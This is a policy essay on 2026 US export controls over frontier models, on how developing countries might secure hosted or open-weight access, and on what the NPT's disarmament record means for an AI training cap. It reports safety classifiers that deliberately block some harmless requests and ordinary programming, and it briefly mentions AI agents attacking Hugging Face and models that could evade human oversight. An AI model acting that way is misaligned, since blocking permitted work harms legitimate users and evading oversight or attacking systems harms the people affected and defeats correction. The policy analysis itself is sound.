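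The order may also have been unlawful. American export law covers the release of technology to a foreigner, even inside the United States. According to Harvard Law Review, answering a prompt probably doesn't count as a release, because the user never sees the model's parameters or source code. The rules exempt compiled programs from this provision, even though a patient engineer can work backwards from one to its source code. The government could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation.

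*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Mayer Brown, adds that the export-control bureau itself advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

A court victory would make hosted access somewhat safer, but perhaps not for long, since Congress is considering a bill that would let the bureau control remote access. Members of Congress have also questioned the order. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) opens with the order's implications for "the broader U.S. AI ecosystem". That is a reasonable concern for American legislators, though a foreign user such as a hospital in Accra would have somewhat different concerns.

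### Who gets in?

Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Hindustan Times, citing the Financial Times, lists 14 countries: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, eight countries in Western Europe, Japan, South Korea and India. None is in Africa or Latin America. Anthropic spoke of more than 15 countries, so the list omits at least two, which could be the United States and Britain. There is therefore no evidence that any African or Latin American organisation got access, but the incomplete list does not rule it out.

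Anthropic's selection criteria made such an outcome likely even without prejudice. The company wanted partners whose code many others rely on, and it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Kenya has far fewer people than that, so an attack on a system used only in Kenya could not affect that many. Kenyans benefit when a partner repairs software that their banks also use, but partners have little reason to search for flaws in a payment or health system that only Kenyans use.

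The public and selected users still had different access after the suspension. By September 1 anyone could use the updated Fable 5.1, but Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). This limit has a decent safety reason, since a thief could use the same skills as a defender to find a flaw. A late-developing country still needs to know whether its hospitals and banks can apply, and whether anyone will consider their applications on the merits.

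Abdillahi fears that export controls could divide access to frontier AI by nationality. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so American companies either sold deliberately weakened security products abroad or left foreign markets. The United States loosened the controls because open-source alternatives made them hard to enforce, European countries pushed back together, and businesses wanted to sell. The EU won looser rules for its own members first, and African countries benefited later from a settlement they had no part in making.

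India shows how much access a large customer can obtain. Business Standard's *US lifts curbs on Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that India is Anthropic's second-largest market and was the only developing country on the list of 14. The article also cites unnamed sources who said that some Indian government agencies and private companies had received Mythos. Ten days after the expansion, Washington barred all foreigners, including Indians, from the newer models.

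S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's electronics and IT ministry, asked the US government to explain its export policy and sought assurances that it would not block advanced AI again without warning. Financial Express' *US allows Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for ‘trusted partners’* reports that Indian officials came away with the impression that Washington meant to keep access stable for countries it trusts. That impression is useful to India, but it is not a guarantee, and Lutnick had just shown that he could act within hours. A country with a small market and no special relationship with Washington might not even get a meeting with US officials.

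### Local rules and local data

Hosted access leaves little room to retrain a model for a language such as Hausa. The Fable 5 safeguards suggest that fitting a model to local law may be just as hard. They include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests. Anthropic deliberately set these to block some harmless requests too, to leave a margin for error. After the June order, it worked with the US government to train a stricter classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming more often.

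Suppose Kenyan law authorises an agency to test the security of the country's banks. If the agency asks Fable 5 for help, the classifiers may block the request, in which case the older Opus 4.8 will answer instead. Kenyan law can't change that. Anthropic plans to extend a verification programme that gives approved organisations stronger tools for particular defensive tasks. This could solve the agency's problem, but Anthropic would still decide whether the agency qualified.

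Retaining customers' data can make a model safer but also make a foreign ministry less willing to use it. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and stop attempts to bypass the safeguards, and it concedes that this policy has real drawbacks with customers. It has also promised to tell the US government quickly about significant misuse and to share its threat reports with the government before publishing them. These commitments don't mean that American officials read a Ghanaian hospital's questions, but the hospital has to take the company's word for what happens to its data, and a Ghanaian court would have trouble compelling anyone to disclose it.

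Commercial pressure can improve these terms. Axios reports that Anthropic added privacy safeguards for business users in September. A treaty could go further by requiring companies to store foreign users' data under the laws of those users' countries, or to delete it once an automatic check finds nothing suspicious. But deleting data sooner makes it harder to reconstruct an attack that is spread over several weeks.

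### Does use build skill?

Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, is giving Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries and will build products on it for hospitals, governments and banks. Those employees will learn to find good uses for a frontier model, check its output and fit it into a business. They could apply most of that knowledge to another supplier's model. They will learn much less about how to train such a model, which India would need to know if it later wanted to build its own.

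Testing is a more promising skill for a country that accepts a training limit. Before Fable 5 was released, Britain's AI Security Institute tried to break its safeguards. Engineers in Nairobi could learn to do the same without a frontier laboratory nearby, and their government would have its own evidence when a cap came up for renewal. They would need much closer access to models than ordinary customers get. Brookings' *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* describes proposals to help countries with few resources take part in safety work through open-access AI, meaning various forms of model sharing.

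Abdillahi thinks African countries weaken themselves by negotiating one at a time with Washington and the companies. She wants them to negotiate as a bloc, through the African Union or regional bodies, for a formal role in decisions about restoring access. She argues that negotiation is the only remedy fast enough to matter now, because local infrastructure takes years to build and sovereign capacity perhaps a decade.

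That argument is persuasive about timing, but a bloc of small customers would still have little bargaining power as a buyer. Its members would have more to trade if the leading states also needed their signatures on a training limit. They could then demand durable access in return, and they should settle the terms before signing, while a refusal would still hurt the leading states.

A country that mainly wants better schools and clinics can reasonably rely on hosted access if it has a fallback. Hosted access is a poor substitute for domestic frontier capability if the country wants to sell frontier AI, protect its own networks with the best tools, or be sure of keeping a service during a dispute with the model owner's government.

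### Falling back on open-weight models

The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. If that is right, a country that lost hosted access could switch to a downloaded model and lose only a few months of progress. Users of a mathematics tutor or a service that explains government forms might hardly notice the change.

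If the model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, it needs a terabyte of memory. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the parameters alone would fill 13 chips, which would have cost roughly $400,000 in 2025. A health ministry could afford that, but it would also need electricity, staff and many more chips to serve a whole country. A shared regional centre would make this easier. A smaller model could run on a single machine but would be somewhat less capable.

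Anthropic unintentionally provided good evidence for this fallback. When it examined Amazon's findings, it also tested other models, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Kimi identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and produced the same demonstration of how to exploit one. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the findings were unremarkable. But if its tests were sound, security teams abroad could have continued that particular work in June with a model that the US government could not switch off.

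The lag may be longer than the four-month average for the most sensitive abilities. On June 2, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. That is 8 to 14 months after Mythos was announced in April, and those companies might not publish their models' parameters even then. The forecast may be wrong, but a country defending a power grid should plan for the longer wait.

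Many of the best open-weight models come from China, and Abdillahi warns that Chinese models come with content controls that suit the Chinese state. She describes switching from American to Chinese suppliers as a choice between two foreign dependencies. That description fits a hosted Chinese service better than a downloaded model. A Chinese company can stop publishing new versions, but it can't recall a copy in Accra, and Ghanaian engineers can retrain that copy to answer questions it used to avoid. They would still rely on someone abroad to publish its successor.

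### Would frontier limits close this route too?

How well open-weight models could serve as a fallback for hosted access depends on whether the limit covers training or publication. Under a worldwide training cap of 10^26 FLOP, developers could still publish open-weight models trained with up to that much compute. If the leading developers stopped at the cap, open models could catch up, perhaps in four months at their present pace, and would then be about as good as the hosted service. This is one of the better things a late-developing country could get from a cap.

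A much lower cap would have the opposite effect. Under the MIRI agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP, people would mostly have to adapt the open models they already had. This would be tolerable if nobody else could move forward either, but a bad deal if incumbents kept using larger, unpublished models.

A licensing system could cut off late developers' access to new open-weight models without an explicit ban. Safety examiners will be much stricter about publishing a model's parameters than about hosting it, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards and nobody can take them back. Suppose that examiners stop approving new open-weight releases but let companies keep improving their hosted models. The open-weight fallback would be four months behind the hosted models on the first day, 16 months behind after a year and 40 months behind after three years. The late developer would then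 depend on hosted access more than it did before the limit.

The examiner might be right to refuse. If a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, publishing it would put Ghana at risk along with everyone else. A refusal on those grounds should apply only to models with such abilities, and the states that benefit from it should compensate the countries that lose their fallback. The obvious way is to guarantee them hosted access, but only if that access is harder to withdraw than it was in June.

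### Making access last

Using several suppliers protects a customer only if the suppliers fail for different reasons. If each of two companies has a 10% chance of cutting off a country in a given year, and the risks are independent, the country has a 1% chance of losing both. If one government can order both to stop, the chance may be close to 10%. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that during the Anthropic suspension, Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. To avoid this shared risk, a country needs a supplier outside the United States or an open model. But having such alternatives also reduces safety, because a customer who loses a model for a good reason can move to a less careful company, and companies that fear losing customers may be slower to withdraw a dangerous product.

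Governments can require companies to run their models on computers inside the country. This would help with data rules and probably make the service faster. It would do less against an order like Lutnick's, since American jurisdiction generally follows the technology and the company wherever the server is, as Abdillahi notes. It could even strengthen Washington's legal position, because a server in Nairobi would have to hold the model's parameters. According to Harvard Law Review, access to parameters, unlike access to a model's answers, is probably a release of technology. Each extra site also gives thieves another place to steal the parameters. Abdillahi adds that hosting rules make it harder for companies to enter a market, which could slow access to useful tools in health, farming and finance.

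A notice period would have addressed the most alarming feature of the June order, its speed. With 90 days' notice, a hospital could test a replacement and retrain its staff. But if a model could help attackers shut down power stations, 90 days is a long time to leave it running. A government could reduce this conflict by requiring the company to block hacking requests at once, as classifiers already do, while medical and teaching uses continued for the full period. That works only when the company can separate the dangerous use from the rest. If the model itself might be out of control, shutting it down should not have to wait for the notice period to end.

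A treaty could let India enforce the assurances it sought. A supplier state would promise to suspend access only on listed safety grounds, give its reasons within days, and let an outside body review them. If a suspension proved unjustified, the state would pay compensation, and a long suspension would release the affected countries from their own commitments. The treaty should also forbid suspensions that apply only to foreigners, unless the danger is specific to them, so that the supplier's own citizens also have a reason to want service restored. Officials who fear a compensation claim may hesitate to suspend access when the evidence is ambiguous, but reviewing suspensions afterward rather than beforehand would avoid most of the delay.

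Depositing a copy of a model's parameters with a neutral body would give customers the strongest protection against losing access, but it also carries the greatest risk. The neutral body would run the model for them if the company or its government cut them off. But because no government could switch off the copy, none could withdraw it if it turned out to be dangerous. Its safeguards would become less effective as people found new ways around them, and a thief who got the parameters could remove the safeguards entirely.

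It would be safer to deposit an older model. When Fable 5 disappeared, Anthropic's customers still had Opus 4.8, which could do much of the same work. A regional body could keep a model of that generation on secure computers and sell access to it without releasing the parameters. If the model were no more capable than open-weight models anyone can download, storing it would add little danger. It would still be useful, because a clinic that had built its software around that model could keep working without switching models if the developer cut off access.

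## Whether leading powers keep their side: the record of nuclear disarmament

A treaty that caps leading powers' AI training runs, or guarantees access to their models, helps a late developer only if those powers keep to it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the longest-running test of whether leading powers keep such promises. The nuclear powers promised in Article VI to negotiate about giving up their weapons.

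### One sentence on disarmament

While diplomats were drafting the treaty in the 1960s, the non-nuclear states had a "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status", according to the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*. American negotiators therefore wanted to put some obligations on the nuclear powers too. The result was a single sentence in which each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" on effective measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament, which would cover conventional weapons as well.

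Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no deadline more exact than "an early date". The treaty's preamble mentions ending nuclear tests, ending the manufacture of nuclear weapons and liquidating stockpiles, but Article VI doesn't explicitly require any of these. Under the treaty, nobody has a right to inspect the nuclear powers' warheads, and there is no penalty for failing to negotiate.

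The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty set deadlines for inspections but none for disarmament. Under Article III, in UNODA's text of the treaty, the first non-nuclear members had to start negotiating inspection agreements within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and the agreements had to take effect within another 18 months. The treaty entered into force in March 1970, so the agreements were due by about March 1972. A 1968 United Nations draft resolution asked the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament "urgently", but Article VI, the treaty's disarmament clause, does not include that word.

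The International Court of Justice (1996) considered Article VI in an advisory opinion on whether states may ever threaten or use nuclear weapons. Some states argued that by accepting the five powers' possession of the weapons, the parties to the NPT had also accepted that those powers might use them in some circumstances. The Court thought that treaties on making, holding and testing nuclear weapons pointed towards a future general ban on their use but did not amount to one.

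The International Court of Justice found that Article VI requires more on disarmament than its text seems to. Burroughs (2026), in *The Relevance of International Court of Justice Advisory Opinions*, quotes the Court's finding that the article contains "an obligation to achieve a precise result—nuclear disarmament in all its aspects". The judges unanimously held that states must conclude negotiations as well as pursue them. Burroughs, who works for a lawyers' group that opposes nuclear weapons, also infers that the duty binds India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, though he concedes the Court did not expressly say so. He adds that nuclear disarmament does not legally have to wait for general disarmament, and that Russia came close to claiming the opposite in 2026.

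Advisory opinions are not binding, and lawyers still disagree about this one. *The Meaning of Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation*, a legal analysis, calls the nature and exact scope of the obligation uncertain. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons, tried to enforce the duty in 2014 by suing all nine nuclear-armed states. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because only those three had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. The Court dismissed all three cases in 2016 because it found that no legal dispute had existed between the parties when the Marshall Islands sued. No court has ruled on whether a nuclear power has broken Article VI.

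### The promises of 1995, 2000 and 2010

The non-nuclear states tried to make the duty more specific. They had the most leverage in 1995, when they agreed to make the treaty permanent as part of a package that included disarmament principles and a resolution on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2000 the nuclear powers accepted 13 practical steps, including an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. A 64-point action plan followed in 2010.

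| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1995: finish a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996 | States opened it for signature in September 1996, but it has never entered into force |
| 1995: work towards a Middle East without weapons of mass destruction | No such zone exists |
| 2000: preserve the treaty limiting missile defences and bring START II, a US–Russian arms treaty, into force | The United States left the first in June 2002, and Russia abandoned the second the next day |
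| 2000: aim to finish a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons within five years | There is still no treaty |
| 2010: hold a conference on the Middle East zone in 2012 | The organisers postponed it and never held it |
| 2010: nuclear powers report on their disarmament efforts in 2014 | They reported |

The nuclear powers have a poor but uneven record of keeping their disarmament commitments. They delivered the report, which required little of them and which they could write alone. The deadline for the test ban also did some good, because negotiators finished the text on time. But states can meet a deadline for finishing a text more easily than one for being bound by it. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and the United States and China are among those that have not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

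### Three conferences without an agreement

NPT members normally review the treaty every five years and adopt documents by consensus, so a few of the nearly two hundred governments can block a document. The last three conferences ended without a final document, and none broke down directly over the five powers' failure to disarm.

In 2015 the United States, supported by Britain and Canada, rejected a plan for a conference on the Middle East zone. In August 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. The third failure came on May 22, 2026, after four weeks of talks in New York. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on language naming Iran, including a statement that it could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused, and complained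 that the draft no longer included a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

The conference's president, Vietnam's UN ambassador Do Hung Viet, decided not to put the document to the members. "No one blocked consensus", he said, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Treaty Talks End Without Deal Amid US-Iran Dispute*. He still called a third failure "disastrous" for the treaty.

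Goodman (2026) observes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that each of the three deadlocks was over a single regional issue, and thinks that these conferences should not focus on such issues. That is right about the immediate causes, so critics can't simply count each deadlock as a judgment on the disarmament record. But in 2015 the regional issue was itself an unkept promise. The United States, Britain and Russia had sponsored the Middle East resolution in 1995 to help win the treaty's permanent extension, and twenty years later two of them opposed the proposed next step.

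By the time the 2026 text failed over Iran, it no longer contained a direct call for Washington and Moscow to negotiate new limits on their arsenals, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). If Iran and the United States had settled their dispute, the members might have agreed on a document that required very little of the nuclear powers.

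### More than four-fifths of the warheads are gone

The nuclear powers have a serious defence. The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell by 83%, from about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 at the beginning of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Most of the weapons belonged to the United States and the Soviet Union, which negotiated several treaties to limit or reduce them, as Article VI calls for. Late developers would welcome a concession of that size from AI incumbents.

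Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the reduction happened in the 1990s, when the Cold War had just ended and the two powers had far more weapons than they had a use for. They might have made the same cuts without Article VI, so it is hard to say how much it contributed. Article VI doesn't require a pure motive, but a follower that wants to predict the leaders' behaviour has to consider why they showed restraint, because they may stop when that reason no longer applies.

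The trend has now reversed for warheads that have not been retired, the part of the total that matters most. The rest of each year's total is retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The figures for January 2025 come from the Federation of American Scientists, and those for a year later come from *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

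| Estimated warheads | January 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In military stockpiles, available for use | 9,614 | 9,745 | +131 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 2,627 | 2,442 | −185 |
| Total | 12,241 | 12,187 | −54 |

So the total fell only because the United States and Russia dismantled old weapons faster than the nuclear-armed states added usable ones. The supply of old weapons is limited, and dismantling is slowing. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* reports that the United States dismantled an average of more than 1,000 warheads a year in the 1990s but only 69 in 2023. At the 2023 rate, dismantling its remaining 1,342 retired warheads would take another 19 years. SIPRI expects the world total to start rising in the coming years.

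One year's change is weak evidence by itself. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) explains that part of the increase comes from new information about Russian forces that probably already existed. The two organisations' estimates also aren't independent, since Kristensen and Korda work on both. But governments' announcements also point to an increase. China added about 20 warheads in 2025, Britain raised its ceiling from 225 to 260 in 2021, and President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal in March 2026. France has also stopped publishing the size of its arsenal, as Britain had already done.

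### The last US–Russian limit expires

The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, under its counting rules. It also required them to exchange data about their forces, which outsiders relied on. The two countries stopped exchanging data in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Kristensen and Korda now have to work entirely from estimates, so the rest of the world depends largely on a few researchers to find out what the nuclear powers are doing.

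The American case for letting the limits lapse has some relevance to AI. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said that even a legal extension would not have benefited the United States or the world. As quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, he called the limits "no longer relevant in 2026" because one nuclear power was expanding its arsenal faster than any had in over half a century. He evidently meant China, which was never a party to New START.

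The worry about China's growing arsenal is reasonable, but it arose while China was still far behind. China has about 620 warheads and the United States has about 3,700 in its usable stockpile, roughly six times as many. SIPRI calculates that even if China passes 1,000 by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States has now. A leader can treat a follower's growth as a reason to drop its own limit long before the follower catches up. If the United States and China agreed to cap their AI training, either could make the same argument about India while India was still well below the cap.

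### A ban written by states without the bomb

On July 7, 2017, 122 states voted at the UN to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Only the Netherlands voted against it, and Singapore abstained. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations. The treaty took effect in January 2021 and forbids every party to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It was partly a response to decades of slow progress on disarmament under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

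The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons supplies much of what Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lacks. A nuclear-armed state that joins must take its weapons out of service at once and destroy them under a binding plan, verified by an international authority. In 2022 the parties set the deadline for destruction at ten years, with a possible extension of up to five. But no nuclear-armed state has joined, so the deadline doesn't apply to anyone. The non-nuclear states could write a precise duty without the nuclear powers, but could not bind them to it. They needed to secure such a duty while they still had bargaining power, in 1968 or at the latest in 1995.

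### Was the bargain broken?

On one reading of this history, the NPT was an exchange, and the nuclear powers did not keep their side of it. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, takes this "grand bargain" view of the treaty. His colleague Hans Kristensen says there is growing evidence that those powers are sidelining their commitments or even abandoning them. A late-developing country that accepts this reading will expect the same from AI incumbents and demand that they deliver their side first.

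On the other reading, the treaty was mainly about security between neighbours, which still matters to its members however many warheads Russia keeps. Disarmament was a hope that the nuclear powers encouraged. If they don't fulfil it, members will be angry but will stay in the treaty.

Members' behavior since 1995 fits the second reading better. If their restraint had depended on disarmament, some would probably have left as the promises of 1995 and 2000 went unkept. North Korea did announce its withdrawal, but disarmament was not its main complaint. The countries angriest about Article VI wrote the 2017 treaty but also stayed in the NPT. At the 2026 conference, members still stressed their general support for the NPT, according to the Arms Control Association.

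This evidence has limits, because a state might stay in the NPT to protect its supply of nuclear fuel, which is why some joined. The security interest can also weaken. Germany has no bomb and has not left the NPT, but it has said it wants arrangements with France and Britain to supplement the American nuclear weapons that protect it. Resentment may also do damage slowly, by making members less willing to accept stricter inspections or to act together against a state that cheats. Six months after the conference, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

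The broken-bargain reading seems right about what many non-nuclear states were told, and the security reading seems right about why most of them have kept their own promise. This is discouraging for an AI treaty, which would mostly lack the fear of neighbours that held the NPT together and so would have to depend much more on its clauses. It would still rest on exchanging followers' restraint for leaders' restraint and benefits, but that exchange resembles the part of the NPT that the nuclear powers kept worst.

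### Dates for the leaders

An AI treaty modelled on Article VI might commit each party to negotiate in good faith on measures to slow the AI race at an early date. An American company could train a model ten times larger the following month, and the US government could still truthfully say that talks were continuing.

A better clause would name an act, a measure and a day. For example, from January 1, 2029, no party may allow a training run above 10^26 FLOP on its territory. Whether such a run took place is a question of fact, and a government couldn't excuse one by blaming another government for slow talks. The experience with the test ban suggests that the duty should not wait for 44 states to ratify, because any of them could then hold it up, and that the leaders' duty should start on a date set in the treaty rather than by a later conference.

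The choice of measure also matters. The number of warheads fell by 83%, but Kristensen and colleagues describe today's forces as "vastly more capable" than those of the 1950s. A cap on training likewise leaves room for capabilities to grow through AI-assisted research, so the dated duties need to cover that research too.

If the leading powers won't accept a date for stopping, other countries learn before signing that the commitment is open-ended. A government that says it needs flexibility about when to stop may intend to stop eventually, but other countries should not give up anything permanent in exchange.

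### Inspecting the leaders first

The nuclear powers have let inspectors into some of their civilian plants, which the NPT doesn't require, but have not let them count warheads. Under New START, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces, but countries without nuclear weapons, such as Mexico, could not take part.

An AI treaty should inspect the leaders first, since the large training runs happen in their data centres. For example, the leaders could sign in January 2028 and declare their large data centres within six months. An international team would then have six months to check the declarations and publish its findings. Followers' reporting duties would begin in January 2029, but only if the team confirmed that it had the access it needed.

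Every party should promise not to host training above the cap from the day it signs, so that companies don't spend 2028 moving their chips to a country with no duties yet. A country already close to the cap by then, as India might be, should come under inspection at the same time as the leaders, since its data centres would be large enough to matter.

American and Chinese officials will object that foreign inspectors might steal secrets or learn about military systems. The objection is serious, and it might justify limiting inspectors to checking a data centre's chips and power use, without reading its code. It doesn't justify making late-developing countries accept inspections first, because a small data centre in Nairobi also has secrets and has much less chance of hiding a dangerous training run.

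### What if a leader defaults?

A reciprocal default clause would release followers from their duties if a leader broke its own. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already has a similar rule, under which a serious breach by one party can allow others to suspend the treaty in some circumstances. But somebody has to prove the breach, and Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes that very difficult. An AI treaty with a fixed date and a cap could define in advance what counts as a default.

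The clause would work badly if it released follower countries from all their obligations, even though it sounds fair. Most of them could not use that freedom, so the threat of releasing Ghana, for example, would hardly worry the United States.

India might be able to use the release, but doing so would add to the danger. Suppose that training above the cap in a newly released country raises the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.05 of a percentage point, and that the catastrophe would cost every country 50 years of national income. The expected cost to each country is 0.0005 × 50 = 0.025 years of income, or 4.75 country-years across 190 other countries. Nearly all of those countries have kept their promises, and the remedy would add to the harm the American breach had already done them.

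The NPT would have had the same problem if Russia's failure to disarm had released every non-nuclear member from its promise not to build nuclear weapons. Saudi Arabia and Iran could both have built bombs lawfully, and each would have been in more danger from the other. Each country's promise protected the other as well as Russia. That is a good reason not to tie non-proliferation directly to disarmament, even though this left the non-nuclear states without a remedy.

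If the United States breaks the cap and the clause also releases China, the other leader, one breach restarts the race. If the clause doesn't release China, China has to stay under the cap while its rival pulls ahead, and no Chinese government would sign a treaty with that term. A leader that wanted to escape the treaty could also break the cap deliberately, wait for others to use their release, and then cite their training runs as proof that the treaty had failed. A small or accidental breach, such as a run that exceeded the limit by 1% because of an accounting error, should not release sixty countries at once.

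A narrower clause would keep the duties that protect everyone and suspend those that mainly benefit the defaulting leader. For instance, followers could stop paying into the treaty's budget or withdraw trade concessions they had granted in exchange for the leader's restraint. They should keep their promise not to host unlicensed training, because a defaulting leader's companies might be the first to ask to train there. The defaulter should lose its vote on renewing the cap until inspectors confirm that the breach has ended. The other leader is harder to accommodate. It might be allowed to match the breach if the defaulter doesn't return to compliance within a short period, which is dangerous but probably the least it would accept.

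Leading powers could also deposit money before the followers' duties begin and forfeit it if they break the cap. The deposit deters a breach only if its size, multiplied by the chance of losing it, exceeds what the leading power expects to gain. If a forbidden training run is worth $100 billion and the chance of detection and forfeiture is one in two, the deposit must exceed $200 billion. No government is likely to hand over that much. A smaller deposit could still compensate followers, but they would profit if a breach were found. Inspectors who receive none of the money should therefore decide whether a breach occurred, and the accused state should have no veto over their decision.

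## What developing countries have signed, voted for and said

Critics and defenders of AI limits both claim to speak for late-developing countries. The governments of those countries have also stated their own positions by signing summit declarations, voting in the UN General Assembly and addressing the Security Council. Summit declarations and Assembly resolutions are not legally binding, so a government can support one without giving up any chips. Their support is better evidence of what they will say in public than of what they would accept in a treaty.

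### Four summit declarations

Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The signatories included Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda, along with the United States and China. The declaration warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It also welcomes policies that could help developing countries "strengthen AI capacity building".

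The Bletchley Declaration makes it hard to argue that only rich countries worry about an AI catastrophe, since Kenya and India expressed the same worry by signing it nearly three years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But Britain chose whom to invite, only three of Africa's 54 countries signed, and the declaration doesn't restrict anything.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two main texts. Ten rich countries and the EU issued the leaders' declaration. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a statement. Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda joined it, but China did not. The ministers described models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight. They agreed to work on thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and said AI's benefits should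 be shared equitably. That agreement was probably the closest the summits came to a limit, because governments could later have required a licence for any model above the thresholds.

The Paris summit of February 2025 did not finish that work. Its statement lists "promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides" as its first priority and contains little about catastrophic risks. About 60 countries and organisations signed it, including Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, the African Union Commission and China. The United States and Britain refused to sign.

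More developing countries signed in Paris than at Bletchley or Seoul, but this doesn't show that they care more about access than about safety, because more of them took part in Paris and nobody asked them to choose between the two. India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed at all three summits. The simplest explanation is that they worry about the danger and also want the technology.

Roughly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which went further in the same direction. It supports wider access to basic AI resources through a voluntary charter, and its approach to safety is also voluntary. The United States had rejected the Paris statement a year earlier, so its support suggests that the Delhi declaration committed the leading powers to very little. None of the four declarations caps frontier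 training.

### The agreements of 2024

The General Assembly adopted its first AI resolution in March 2024. The United States drafted it, and it passed without a vote (Mishra 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). It promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that also benefits sustainable development. More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it (Mills 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*).

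China's resolution followed in July 2024. It asked the international community to give developing countries more access to AI, and the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reports that 140 countries supported it. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support to Equalize Global* reports that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, cited a widening gap in AI technology between developed and developing countries. China already competes with the United States in AI, and Fu also used the occasion to argue for Chinese companies by criticising planned American sanctions on investment in China's AI sector.

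Both resolutions concern civilian AI. Each power supported the other's text, which suggests that in 2024 neither saw safety and access as conflicting goals. The Assembly can adopt a text without a vote if nobody requests one, so adoption shows that hardly any government objected to either resolution strongly enough to oppose it, but it doesn't prove that every government agreed with every sentence.

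Many developing countries also complained about who was making the rules. In September 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly from the Global South, had taken part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, while seven countries had taken part in all of them. An international agreement based on those initiatives would have started without most of the countries it was supposed to protect.

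### A vote for a seat at the table

The scientific panel was meant to address part of this complaint. The Assembly created it in August 2025, along with a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia, China and many developing countries.

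Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries that negotiate together at the UN, and for China. According to the United Nations' record, it repeated their call for international rules that would give developing countries a fair say in how the world governs AI. It also said that well-governed AI could improve public services, education and health, and regretted that the United States had called for a vote. Iran asked for developing countries' voices to be heard, and Mexico welcomed the range of technological development among the members' home countries.

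China urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Many poorer countries want the same, but the request also suits China, which hopes to supply their technology.

The vote is good evidence that developing countries want a say in how governments assess AI, and some evidence that they accept the danger as a proper subject for the UN, since assessing risks is part of the panel's job. But it isn't evidence either way on whether they want limits on frontier AI. A government could support the panel because it expects the scientists to warn of catastrophe or to show that the companies' claims are exaggerated.

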